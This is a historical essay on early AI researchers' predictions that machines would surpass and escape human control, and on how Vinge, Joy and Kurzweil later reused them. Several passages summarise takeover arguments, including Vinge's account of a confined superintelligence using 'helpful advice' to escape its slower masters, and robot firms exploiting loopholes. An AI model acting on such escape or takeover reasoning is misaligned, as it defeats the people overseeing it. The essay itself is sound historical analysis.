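Fredkin ranked the appearance of AI alongside those of the universe and life in importance, but an event can be important without being good, as the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was. The universe and life had also already appeared, while the AI he had in mind was still a prediction in 1982.

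### The chess prize

In 1980 Fredkin offered $100,000 to whoever developed the first computer program to win the world chess championship. This was odd for someone who expected clever machines to escape their owners, since the prize rewarded people for making machines better but not for keeping them under control. Even if nobody can prevent such machines, it can matter a great deal whether they arrive in 20 years or 50, because people can use the extra time to prepare. But if Fredkin was sure they were coming anyway, he may have thought that encouraging them did no harm.

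Still, a chess prize was a very safe way to encourage AI. It also set a clear test, beating the champion, whereas people could disagree about whether a machine had reached the "adult human level" in Michie's poll.

Smaller awards came first, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won $5,000 for Belle, the first machine to reach master level. In 1989 five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon won $10,000 for Deep Thought, the first to reach the level of an international master. The team that built its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, collected the $100,000 in 1997, after the machine beat Kasparov. That was 17 years after Fredkin offered the money and 30 years after Simon's deadline.

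By then a machine had surpassed every human at chess, which many people had taken as a mark of intelligence, without anyone losing control of it. Deep Blue had no goal beyond the next game, and anyone at IBM could have switched it off. Its builders told reporters that the worldwide debate about man and machine had surprised them. One of them, Feng Hsu, said in the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* that some people were apprehensive about the future, but that they should remember "a computer is a tool". Deep Blue was a tool, but Fredkin had predicted machines that would not be content to be tools, and winning at chess did not bring such machines much closer.

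## Warning, provocation or publicity

Fredkin told McCorduck that people would have great trouble controlling machines far smarter than themselves, and then offered $100,000 for a program that could beat the world chess champion. According to *Life*, Minsky had warned the Pentagon that AI was leading into dangerous territory, but he continued the work with Pentagon funding. Readers may reasonably ask whether either man meant what he said.

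Someone who gives a warning believes something bad may happen and wants people to prevent it. A provocateur says more than he believes, to start an argument or make people think. A publicist says whatever will bring attention or money. These motives can mix, since a sincere warning may also help win a grant. A researcher could also sincerely expect machines to take over and be pleased about it, in which case his prediction was not a warning.

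Four tests help to tell these apart:

1. *Consistency.* Did he say the same thing in private and in his technical work?
2. *Persistence.* Did he keep saying it when it no longer paid?
3. *Cost.* Did he risk money or reputation by saying it?
4. *Action.* Did he behave as if it were true?

If a researcher repeated his prediction consistently and for years, even when doing so harmed him, that can show only that he believed it. His actions may also show whether it worried him, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because even people who know they will die put off making a will for decades.

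### The Pentagon's money

In its first decades AI produced almost nothing that a company could sell, so its health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a history of computing column in Communications of the ACM. The main sponsor in the United States was ARPA. Project MAC had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Dependence on sponsors gave researchers an obvious reason to make large promises.

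Researchers had less reason to make these predictions in magazines to win ARPA funding, because ARPA gave its money without formal competitive review, mostly to people its officials knew. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, gave MIT a great deal of money, went back there to run Project MAC, and later returned to ARPA. Minsky's group belonged to Project MAC, so he had little need of *Life* to get Licklider's attention.

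The terms of military funding became stricter around the time of Darrach's article. The Mansfield Amendment, which the National Research Council dates to 1969, limited the Defense Department to basic research with "direct and apparent" utility to specific military functions. The column in Communications of the ACM gives 1973 as the date of the law that restricted ARPA. If the earlier date is right, Minsky talked to Darrach just as his sponsors were beginning to ask for justifications.

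Historians disagree about how much money AI lost. Garvey (2018) reports in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that Moravec later recalled ARPA deciding to teach some researchers a lesson and cutting contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". But the National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although ARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. The Council's history relies mainly on published accounts and interviews, so it doesn't settle how much was lost. Both accounts could be right if a few projects lost nearly all their funding but the laboratories as a whole did not.

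The field was growing. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the main American computing society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Still, researchers who feared losing their funding had a motive to exaggerate, whether or not they lost it.

It is much less clear that talk of machines taking over would have helped. A machine that can tell a joke and play office politics has no direct and apparent military function. Skinner also describes highbrow and popular culture as especially critical of artificial intelligence in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A professor's suggestion that computers might keep humans as pets was unlikely to win support for AI from people who already distrusted computers.

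*Life* reports Minsky saying that the Russians were only about three years behind. He was explaining why Americans might be unable to switch off a dangerous computer. Of the remarks in the article, this one sounds most like an appeal for funds, and warnings about foreign rivals could bring in money. In the early 1980s, as Garvey recounts, Feigenbaum toured American computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm about Japan's computer project, and the United States soon answered with a billion-dollar program. But the danger Minsky described would be an odd thing to mention to a sponsor he wanted to pay for the computer.

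Garvey also argues that Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions led ARPA to start funding AI. The timing supports this only weakly, because ARPA did not open its computing office until 1962. When Richard Bellman complained in 1958 that the predictions were not scientific writing, Simon and Newell said they had made them to get some of society's intellectual leaders to concern themselves with developments that they judged "to be only a decade off". This was a mild warning, since they were telling people to prepare, but it would also have been very good publicity.

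Moravec described how the need for money could distort what researchers said. He recalled that their early promises to ARPA were much too optimistic and that they delivered much less. They felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more.

Some researchers asked their sponsors to expect less. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that would understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. With $3 million a year at stake, his advisers proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The advisers included Newell, who had helped to write the boldest forecasts of the 1950s.

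After five years, a system from Carnegie Mellon came close to the program's modest goals and may have exceeded them, but researchers and officials disagreed about how to test it, and ARPA dropped the planned second phase. Newell's advice suggests that researchers could be more careful with a sponsor who would hold them to a numerical target than with the public, who would not. This is evidence against the idea that they made their wildest claims to get contracts, but it doesn't show that they believed those claims.

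Some of the researchers enjoyed the attention. Minsky advised the makers of *2001* on HAL, and SRI's scientists introduced their robot to a reporter as a person. According to the National Research Council, early researchers' "bold visions" grew into excessive claims as they reached the public. Journalists would then share the blame, which is fair in Darrach's case.

### A robot in the men's department

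In 1977 AI researchers attacked an exciting false claim that they could have let stand. Quasar Industries, a company in New Jersey, was touring shopping centers with a robot that it said understood 4,000 words and could vacuum, wash dishes and teach children French. It promised to sell such robots within two years for $4,000 each. *Newsweek* and other publications reported the claims as fact, according to a Stanford press release (Blakeslee, 1977).

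When a department store in Pittsburgh advertised a robot, friends called people at Carnegie Mellon to ask why it understood speech so much better than the university's own programs. Four members of the computer science department went to see it. The robot, which looked like an aerosol can on wheels and stood five feet two inches tall, was talking to a crowd among the three-piece suits. It never hit anything, even though it didn't seem able to detect objects in its way and covering its faceplate didn't change its behavior.

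A man in a blue suit stood about ten feet away with his hand to his mouth. Whenever the robot talked, he muttered into his hand. A second team followed the robot to another store, where they found a man with one hand inside an airline bag. When they challenged him, he got very excited and called for store officials to take them away. The researchers concluded that the robot was a radio-controlled puppet. Two graduate students, Brian Reid and Mark Fox, described the investigation in a memo to colleagues at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

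McCarthy called the robot a fraud and the press "extraordinarily irresponsible" for not asking experts about it. Asked how far off the real thing was, he gave his usual range of five to 500 years and, if he had to center it, 40 years, which would be 2017. Moravec, who worked in McCarthy's laboratory, had suggested in an essay dated July 1976 that machines might match people in about ten years. McCarthy also said a household robot would have to be reliable enough never to mistake a baby for part of a stack of pillows.

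The Quasar affair shows that leading researchers did not welcome every kind of publicity. It is weaker evidence that they objected out of honesty alone, because Quasar was making their own work look bad and might have left the public disappointed with all robots. The claim was also unusually easy to check, unlike a forecast for 1986, because anyone could walk into the store and watch the man in the blue suit.

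McCarthy hoped that the press would learn to distinguish promoters from scientists. This would not have addressed Weizenbaum's complaint, made the year before, that some of the scientists spoke irresponsibly to lay audiences.

### Minsky

Before the science writer John Horgan interviewed Minsky in May 1993, a former associate of Minsky's pleaded with him not to take advantage of Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks. The associate told Horgan to ask whether Minsky meant what he said, and "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". Horgan (2026) tells the story in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised version of a profile from his 1996 book. In the interview, Minsky said he had already solved the problem of consciousness and that some computer programs were "extremely conscious", much more so than people.

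This is the best evidence that Minsky liked to provoke. It comes from an unnamed person who wanted to protect him, more than 20 years after the *Life* article, but it fits what else we know about him. Bolter saw the same habit in the field as a whole. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1984 that AI's proponents "enjoy the controversy" and had added to it with extravagant claims, though he named Simon and not Minsky.

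The associate had a single conversation in mind, but the rule also fits Minsky's whole career quite well. He repeatedly said that machines would surpass people, in signed articles from 1966 to 1994. He raised the danger of losing control in 1966 and 1982, and a third time if the *Life* article is counted. The forecast of "three to eight years" appears only in *Life*, and he later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

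Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) is especially useful because he published it first in *AI Magazine*, where his colleagues would read it. He argued that programs might one day understand themselves well enough to change and improve themselves, and added, "This might not be so wise to do." He expected that making machines as smart as people would take "a long time." The last date in the *Life* forecast had passed four years earlier, and Minsky was telling other researchers much the same thing he had written in the 1960s, without the short timetable.

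Minsky's real opinions are easy to mistake for provocations, as his interview with Horgan shows. He told Horgan that machines would soon surpass people as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. Minsky went on to call humans "dressed up chimpanzees" who should devote themselves to creating beings smarter than they are.

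The next year he defended much the same view in *Scientific American*. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered that they would, "but they will be our children". He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", and said he preferred Moravec's idea of machines as "mind-children". So the insult to Horgan was probably a joke or a flash of temper, but he was willing to publish the opinion behind it.

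Minsky also held this view when AI was out of favor. Colleagues had advised Horgan not to ask too bluntly about the field's falling fortunes, and Minsky said he no longer considered MIT's AI laboratory, which he had founded, a serious research institution. A man who talked about superhuman machines only to raise money for his laboratory would not have told a reporter that. But by then he was famous and secure, so he risked little by voicing outrageous opinions.

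Minsky's attitude to losing control changed. In 1982 he thought it lucky that his generation could leave later ones to decide whether to build machines better than themselves. By 1994 he had turned to other questions, such as what the mind-children should know, how many of them people should make, and who should choose their attributes. He urged care with anything that could reproduce itself, but he didn't discuss whether the machines would do as people asked.

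Minsky's reason seems to be that he expected people to replace their brains with better ones, part by part, until people and machines were the same. This would remove the danger only for those who made the change. He reported that when he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three-quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. Many of them would presumably have stayed as they were and shared the earth with minds that worked a million times faster.

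*Life* is the only source for the claim that Minsky had warned the Pentagon "again and again". The column in Communications of the ACM cites his remark that Defense Department money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. That remark doesn't suggest much alarm, though one can like a sponsor for leaving researchers alone and still fear what it may do with the results.

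Minsky almost certainly meant it when he said that machines would surpass people. At least until the early 1980s, he probably also meant it when he said that people might lose control of them, though the idea never seems to have frightened him much. The joke about pets was a provocation, and the timetable probably was too, if he gave it to Darrach at all.

### Moravec

The evidence that Moravec believed his predictions is stronger. He made the same argument for decades, and it came directly from his technical work on robot vision.

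In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers*, Moravec argued that AI researchers' machines were much too small, though he thought that saying this could hurt the field. He wrote that researchers had once suspected as much but had since swept the idea "under the rug". He blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nobody could do anything about it, and a fear that admitting it would make AI look impractical and lead to "reduced funding". McCarthy, who ran his laboratory, disagreed with him in writing.

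This was less risky to say than it sounds. Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, which would have given a sponsor a reason to buy many processors. The lack of computing power was also an excuse for the field's slow progress. There is no sign that the argument harmed him, since he went on to a post at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Still, he published it for general readers in a science fiction magazine, where the Defense Department was unlikely to look for research proposals.

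Moravec kept making predictions after his early dates had failed. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates and expected robots that learned like mammals to appear over the next half century. *Scientific American* introduced *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) with the forecast that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In 1976, Moravec had put that event ten years away. He kept the rest of his argument but moved the date beyond the end of his own career, whereas a publicist might have been expected to keep it ten years away.

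Moravec wanted people to build their successors, so his prediction was not a warning. In *Today's Computers* he wrote that trying to "hobble" the growth of machine culture was an almost certain recipe for long-term suicide. He spent his working life on robots, so his actions matched his words better than the other two men's did.

### Fredkin

McCarthy attributed the memo Weizenbaum quoted to Fredkin. If that is correct, Fredkin is the only one of the three for whom there is evidence of what he said in private. The memo was meant for colleagues, so it can't have been publicity, whoever wrote it. Fredkin also spoke publicly, talking to McCorduck under his own name in the 1970s, and he was still ranking AI with the origin of life in 1982.

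Money probably did not motivate Fredkin. He had directed Project MAC, which the Defense Department funded, but he left that job years before McCorduck's book appeared, and his own company had already succeeded. He seems to have enjoyed making large statements for their own sake. He also thought the universe was a computer, so he had little need to exaggerate his opinion of computers to get a reaction.

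The chess prize suggests that he was not trying to discourage AI research. A warning is useful only to people who can still act on it, so if he thought that intelligent machines were coming whatever anyone did, his remarks about control were sincere but closer to a prediction than a warning.

### Why did so few of them work on control?

Anyone who expects machines to escape human control, and thinks that would be terrible, has a strong reason to work on controlling them. Almost none of these researchers did such work. At least three explanations are possible, and they fit different people.

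One explanation, which Minsky gave in 1982 when he left the choice to future generations, is that the danger seemed far away. That is a sensible answer for someone who thinks the machines are many decades off, since he can't know what they will be like, but it would have been a bad one in 1970 for someone who expected a machine of average human intelligence by 1978, especially if he also believed, as *Life* reported, that researchers had to solve the problem of control first. Either Minsky did not believe the timetable, which his other writings make more likely, or he did not take the danger very seriously.

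Moravec gave dates as early as 1986, so distance in time can't explain why he didn't work on controlling the machines. He had no reason to, because he welcomed them as humanity's heirs and expected even benevolent ones to outclass people.

The third explanation is that nobody knew how to begin. Minsky wrote in 1982 that researchers could not yet make a program with enough common sense to understand even the simple problem-solving programs of the day. He also saw that the danger might be hard to separate from the usefulness:

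1. A robot with an important, long-range task needs to know what it can do, or it will start projects that it can't finish.
2. To solve new kinds of problems, it may need to understand how it already solves easier ones.
3. A machine that understands itself this well can also change itself.
4. If that goes on long enough, it may end up with a richer mental life than people have.

If this is right, people can't simply leave out the ability that makes the machine dangerous, because the machine would not be much use without it. Minsky offered this only as a possibility, but it helps explain why a researcher could see the problem and still have no experiment to run.

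There was also nobody to pay for a study of how to control machines that did not exist. Such a study would have had trouble passing the Mansfield Amendment's test of direct military use. A lack of funding would not have stopped anyone from writing an essay, though, and Moravec wrote four about the machines' success.

Some researchers may have thought they were already working on safety. McCarthy treated a robot that mistakes a baby for a pillow as a problem of intelligence that better programs would solve. Greater intelligence would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't prevent the harm that had worried Wiener, which came from a machine that recognizes people perfectly well but has been given the wrong goal.

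Researchers in the 1970s knew too little to solve the problem, but that is a poor explanation for why they didn't start working on it. The group that met at Lake Como in 1972 had already proposed auditing programs and writing other programs to explain them, and researchers could have tried both on the software they had. Minsky's likelier reason was that he thought there was plenty of time. Moravec did not want to stop the machines at all, and Fredkin probably didn't believe that anyone could.

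## How singularity writers used the predictions, 1983 to 2005

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls an opinion piece he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983 his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He uses "technological singularity" to mean the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones, after which people can no longer predict the future.

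Minsky, Moravec and Fredkin had all told the public in the 1970s that machines would surpass humans, but two of the best-known works on the singularity made little use of those predictions. Neither Vinge's 1993 paper nor Bill Joy's 2000 attack on the whole prospect quotes the *Life* article, Fredkin or McCorduck's history. Both cite Moravec, but they draw on books he wrote later. His argument of the 1970s reached Vinge and Joy because he kept rewriting it.

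### Moravec rewrites his essays

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, explains how *Today's Computers*, the article that *Analog* bought in 1978, grew into *Mind Children* (1988) and then *Robot*. He gives a different forecast of humanlike performance for each stage:

- The article proposed a crash program that might produce one humanlike machine in as little as ten years, for billions of dollars.
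- Updates of the article expected it from multimillion-dollar computers in 20 years.
- *Mind Children* expected it from $10,000 personal computers in 40 years.
- *Robot* expected it from $1,000 computers in 40 years.

By this account, the date in *Mind Children* was about 2028, but Blair's interview gives it as 2040. Moravec was using 2040 by 1995, when *Wired* published *Superhumanism*, Platt's profile of him.

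Moravec's forecasts changed less than the dates alone suggest, because they were for machines at different prices. In 1976 he expected the first machines in 1986 and machines as cheap as a pocket calculator in 2001. In 1998 he expected a $1,000 machine in about 2038. His record is still poor, because his forecast for cheap machines slipped by about 37 years in 22 years.

Moravec later called the article a "polemic" against the field's "pervasive pessimism" and described the article's call for billions of dollars as implausible. He told Platt that he had made "overoptimistic assumptions about the rate of progress of computers". This explanation concerns only hardware. The preface also mentions McCarthy's view that existing computers lacked only the right programs, but it omits McCarthy's doubt that current ideas would be enough even on far faster computers. That doubt applies equally to Moravec's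 later forecasts.

McCarthy's *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* confirms that part of the book repeated earlier material. He found its history of computers rather dull because it was "a rehash of previously presented material", and preferred the later chapters. He also asked for fuller references so that readers could track down other people's ideas.

*Mind Children* restates Moravec's view that machines are humanity's heirs. In the 1970s he had already written of a descendant of our culture but not our genes. In the book, he expected machines to become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, completing the "new genetic takeover". A description of the book on a Social Science Research Council website presents it as an invitation to speculate about a "wonderful postbiological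 future", not a warning of a takeover by robots.

Publishers abroad presented Moravec's book differently. His publication record lists German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese editions from 1990 to 1992. The French title, *Une vie après la vie* ("a life after life"), could suggest a book about immortality, while the German subtitle describes a race between human and artificial intelligence.

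### *The Universal Robot*

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, turned the argument into a schedule for general-purpose robots, with a new generation every ten years:

1. From about 2000, robots have "the brain power of a reptile, and the personality of a washing machine".
2. From 2010, they learn from reward and punishment. A robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef in your kitchen gradually learns to use its other hand.
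3. From 2020, they rehearse a task many times in simulation before they try it.
4. From 2030, they combine the simulation with a program that reasons, and have most human abilities.

After 2050, these robots and their successors could replace people "in every essential task".

Moravec kept a similar schedule in *Robot*, where he compared the four generations with a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. But he noted in the preface that evolution took 300 million years to get from a tiny ancestral animal to something like a lizard, then 150 million to reach a mouse, 70 million to reach a monkey and 50 million to reach a human. He concluded that his even steps were probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run. In 1978 he had picked different milestones and found that each step took evolution 300 million years. Whether the comparison suggests steady or accelerating progress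 evidently depends on which animals one chooses.

His estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold between 1976 and 1998. In 1991, about halfway through that increase, he put it at ten trillion arithmetic operations a second, equal to 10,000 of the Cray 2 supercomputers of the day.

*The Universal Robot* offers people a gentler fate than the essays did. In *Today's Computers* they were a "parasitic drag" on the machines. Now they would live on earth in a "nature preserve subsidized from space" while the machines expanded into the rest of the universe. The machines would still displace people, whose position would be roughly that of the pets in Minsky's joke, because they would survive only as long as the machines kept supporting them.

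Moravec expects the machines to pay the subsidy because they are "sharing our goals" and "being shaped by our values". But near the start of the paper he predicts that robots will "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own", which would make the values they started with a weak guarantee. He doesn't explain why the machines would keep paying after that change, or why those that paid would not lose out to those that didn't.

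Moravec's prediction that robots will acquire their own purposes matches what Fredkin told McCorduck. Moravec adds that robots will also become indispensable, much as Darrach had reported in *Life* that society would come to depend on its computers. Moravec cites neither McCorduck nor *Life*. He may well have thought of both points himself, since they are likely to occur to anyone who thinks for long about intelligent machines that serve people.

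Moravec also revised his account of mind transfer. In the 1991 version, the surgeon works through the brain in layers instead of clumps and fine-tunes each simulation until its signals nearly match the originals on a display screen. The patient approves each layer by comparing the signals. In the earlier version, the patient pressed a button and noticed whether anything felt different.

The transferred person can then think 10,000 times faster. Old friends seem to take hours to finish a sentence, so the person edits the program to delay boredom. Fredkin had thought that machines this fast would have little to say to people. Moravec answers that a mind could alter itself to stay interested. After several such changes, though, the friends complain that the person has become more like the machines than the human they knew.

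NASA's archive holds a nearly identical copy of *The Universal Robot*. It probably comes from VISION-21, the NASA-sponsored symposium where Vinge presented his paper in March 1993, though the scan doesn't name the event. Moravec dated *The Universal Robot* July 1991, and it was in the program of that year's Ars Electronica festival, so he did not write it in reply to Vinge.

### Vinge's paper for NASA

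In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

Vinge used Moravec's figures again when he described a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, and that the gap might therefore be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge acknowledged that if they were right, there might never be a singularity.

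Vinge reported the disagreement fairly. But the two minorities' estimates differed by a factor of ten million, and people who disagree that much about the brain can hardly know when computers will match it. Moravec's estimate gave Vinge's date authority mainly because it fell between theirs and most people in the room accepted it.

Vinge doesn't mention any prediction by Minsky in the paper. He refers to Minsky only as a theorist of the mind, when he suggests that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind" (the title of Minsky's 1985 book) with some very competent parts.

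Vinge mentions the field's failed forecasts only in a parenthesis. The writer Charles Platt, who later profiled Moravec, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for 30 years. Vinge responded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Giving dates was an honest answer to the complaint that such forecasts always stay the same distance in the future, but it didn't address the more serious complaint that 30 years of wrong forecasts is evidence against the next one, especially when the new forecaster also reasons from hardware, as Moravec did when he wrongly predicted a date of 1986.

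Vinge quoted I. J. Good at length, including the condition that the machine be docile. After an ellipsis, he added Good's separate forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so the two passages look like parts of one argument. Vinge didn't comment on the fact that the forecast had only seven years left to come true.

Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of the idea. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Fredkin had made much the same point about machines as slaves, but Vinge explained in more detail how they would escape human control.

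The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One day for the masters would feel like more than 2,700 years to the prisoner, who could use that time to devise "helpful advice" that would also make escape possible. The masters could protect themselves only by ignoring the advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine.

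The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favor the dangerous kind. Moravec had used competition to explain why societies with more machines would win, and Vinge usefully extended that reasoning to safety. But his argument had the same weakness as Moravec's. He asserted that forbidding such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first", without considering whether rivals could monitor one another.

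Vinge may have read Moravec's 1979 article in *Analog*, since he had published a story there in 1966 and his list of sources mentions the magazine four times, but the only work of Moravec's he cites is *Mind Children*. The two men certainly influenced each other later, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions. Moravec acknowledged Vinge's contribution to his thinking and put a copy of Vinge's essay, under the title *Technological Singularity*, on the web with the material for *Robot*.

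Vinge thought that an era after humanity could be "pretty bad" and that human extinction might not be the scariest possibility. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors by enhancing themselves, and that those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly. He found even that outcome too strange to call good or evil.

### Kurzweil, Joy and the Unabomber

In autumn 1998, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of his upcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he imagined people gaining near immortality by merging with robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) says that he had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction, and that the book alarmed him.

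The passage that troubled him most describes people who let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decide better. No one deliberately hands over power and the machines don't seize it, but eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make. By then people can't turn the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". Readers of Kurzweil's book learned only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

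Kaczynski's argument is close to the one about the off switch that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970, though there is no sign that he got it from *Life*. His version better explains how people would become dependent on the machines, and it doesn't require a rival power such as the Soviet Union. Both versions assume that people will keep no other way of doing the machines' work.

Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people stayed in control of the machines. A small elite would own them and no longer need everyone else. If the elite were kind, it might look after the rest and adjust them biologically or psychologically to be content, which would reduce them to "the status of domestic animals". This resembles Minsky's joke about computers keeping people as pets, except that the keepers are human and the machines remain under human control.

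Joy found it difficult to admit that the reasoning of Kaczynski, a murderer, had merit. He did not need to rely on Kaczynski, because Minsky, one of the most famous men in AI, had reportedly given a similar argument to *Life*, a mass-market magazine, 30 years earlier. Joy quoted neither Minsky nor *Life*. He instead cited Moravec's *Robot* to show that the fear was respectable, and introduced Moravec as a leader in robotics research.

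Joy quotes Moravec, who compared robots to the mammals that crossed into South America after the Panama isthmus rose and eliminated almost all the marsupials there. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, competition among robot industries would raise the prices of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford them, and people would be "squeezed out of existence".

Moravec's argument about rising prices partly explains how people who owned robot factories could end up with nothing, something the 1970s essays didn't do. But people who owned the industries would own a share of their earnings, so rising prices would hurt only those who owned too little. Moravec went on to say that governments could tax the robots' output and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time.

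Joy printed those hopeful sentences along with the rest of the passage, but he called it "a textbook dystopia" and wrote that in Moravec's view "humans clearly face extinction". Moravec had rejected that kind of description in his 1995 interview with Platt. "I don't consider it a demise," he said, because robots would continue humanity as children continue their parents. Joy thought it far more likely that the robots would "in no sense be our children".

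Joy's summary is harsh but closer to what Moravec predicted. In the same interview, Moravec imagined a bankrupt company leaving its robots unsupervised in space. They would evolve into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and eventually want the earth for their own purposes. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

The interview also shows that Moravec had started to take the problem of controlling machines seriously. Platt asked whether companies run by robots would look for loopholes in their instructions and cheat on their taxes. Moravec proposed police powers and antitrust rules, but agreed that the system was unstable. He said that designing the machines and the laws that governed them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". He had called attempts to hobble the machines a recipe for suicide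 in *Today's Computers*, but now he wanted to restrain them, at least for as long as the restraints worked.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies, as countries had done with biological weapons. When he raised the alarm, people told him that this was nothing new and that experts had already written about it. They were right, as the answers about a takeover in Michie's poll show. But Joy was justified in thinking this a poor reason to do nothing, because an old warning can still be correct.

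Kurzweil put humanity's chance of "making it through" at better than even. He also helped keep Moravec's calculation in circulation by including it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as one of his estimates of the brain's computing power. The calculation extrapolates from the retina, a method Moravec first used in 1976.

The works used the researchers of the 1970s as follows:

| Work | What it uses | Change in meaning | Purpose |
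|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991 | His own *Mind Children* | People get a preserve on earth | To make succession look natural |
| Vinge, 1993 | Moravec's *Mind Children* | None; he gives rival estimates too | To support a date |
| Vinge, 1993 | Minsky's *Society of Mind* | A theory of the human mind now describes superhuman ones | To illustrate |
| Joy, 2000 | Moravec's *Robot* | A hope becomes a threat | To alarm |

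### What dropped out

Anyone who learned about these ideas from Vinge or Joy would have missed most of the 1970s debate about them. The opponents of machine intelligence Vinge names are the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, both from outside AI. He doesn't mention McCarthy's objections to Moravec's reasoning about hardware, or the distant dates in Michie's poll. Both would have helped his readers judge a 30-year forecast.

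Historians of AI repeated Minsky's complaint that *Life* had misquoted him, because they had a reason to ask whether the quotation was accurate. Vinge and Joy didn't use the quotation, so they had no reason to mention his denial. Other writers who took up the *Life* article could therefore easily repeat the quotation without the correction.

The difference between fearing and welcoming replacement survived better because Moravec was still alive and insisted on it, and his critics did so just as strongly. Platt reports that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay about Moravec's ideas. Vinge said that Moravec put the other technological optimists to shame, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

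In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge distinguished between a "soft takeoff", in which machines pass people gradually, and a "hard takeoff", which would be as abrupt as a natural disaster. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. For the soft kind, he referred his audience to Kurzweil and Moravec. By 2005 Moravec was associated with this slow, hopeful version of the singularity, although in the 1970s he had wanted a crash program to match the human mind in ten years.

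## How the predictions are used in arguments about AI forecasts and risk

Since about 2000, skeptics have quoted the "three to eight years" prediction from Minsky's reported remarks in *Life* to show how badly AI researchers forecast. People worried about AI have quoted the lines about computers getting control as an early warning. Few writers on either side mention that Minsky disowned the quotations.

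### Failed forecast or early warning

*Marvin Minsky*, an entry in the online archive of failed forecasts Boys Who Cried AI, shows how skeptics typically use the predictions. It quotes only the sentence with the timetable, gives 1978 as the predicted date, and marks the forecast as closed and incorrect. A 2001 American Heritage article argued that thinking computers, once thought imminent, were now far off. It quoted two of Minsky's predictions and contrasted them with his 1982 remark that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

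*This week in The History of AI* also quotes the timetable, but interprets the joke about pets as a warning not to let intelligent computers control vital systems. This reading is fair because Darrach had just reported that Minsky and Papert wanted the problem of control solved first. The post mistakenly calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

Writers on AI risk can also cite Minsky without quoting *Life*. In 2016 the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in reply to a colleague who had claimed that few experts saw a threat. They listed Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks, and said that, to their knowledge, none of the four had ever called superintelligent AI imminent.

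In Darrach's account in *Life*, Minsky expected a machine of "incalculable" powers by 1979 at the latest. A writer who cites the interview as a warning therefore can't also say that the people who gave the early warnings never expected such machines soon. That claim is true of Minsky only if the *Life* timetable is wrong.

Dafoe and Russell's argument does not depend on any date. They quote Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is close. The danger they describe comes from people giving objectives to a machine more intelligent than they are, with results that are hard to predict and may be impossible to reverse.

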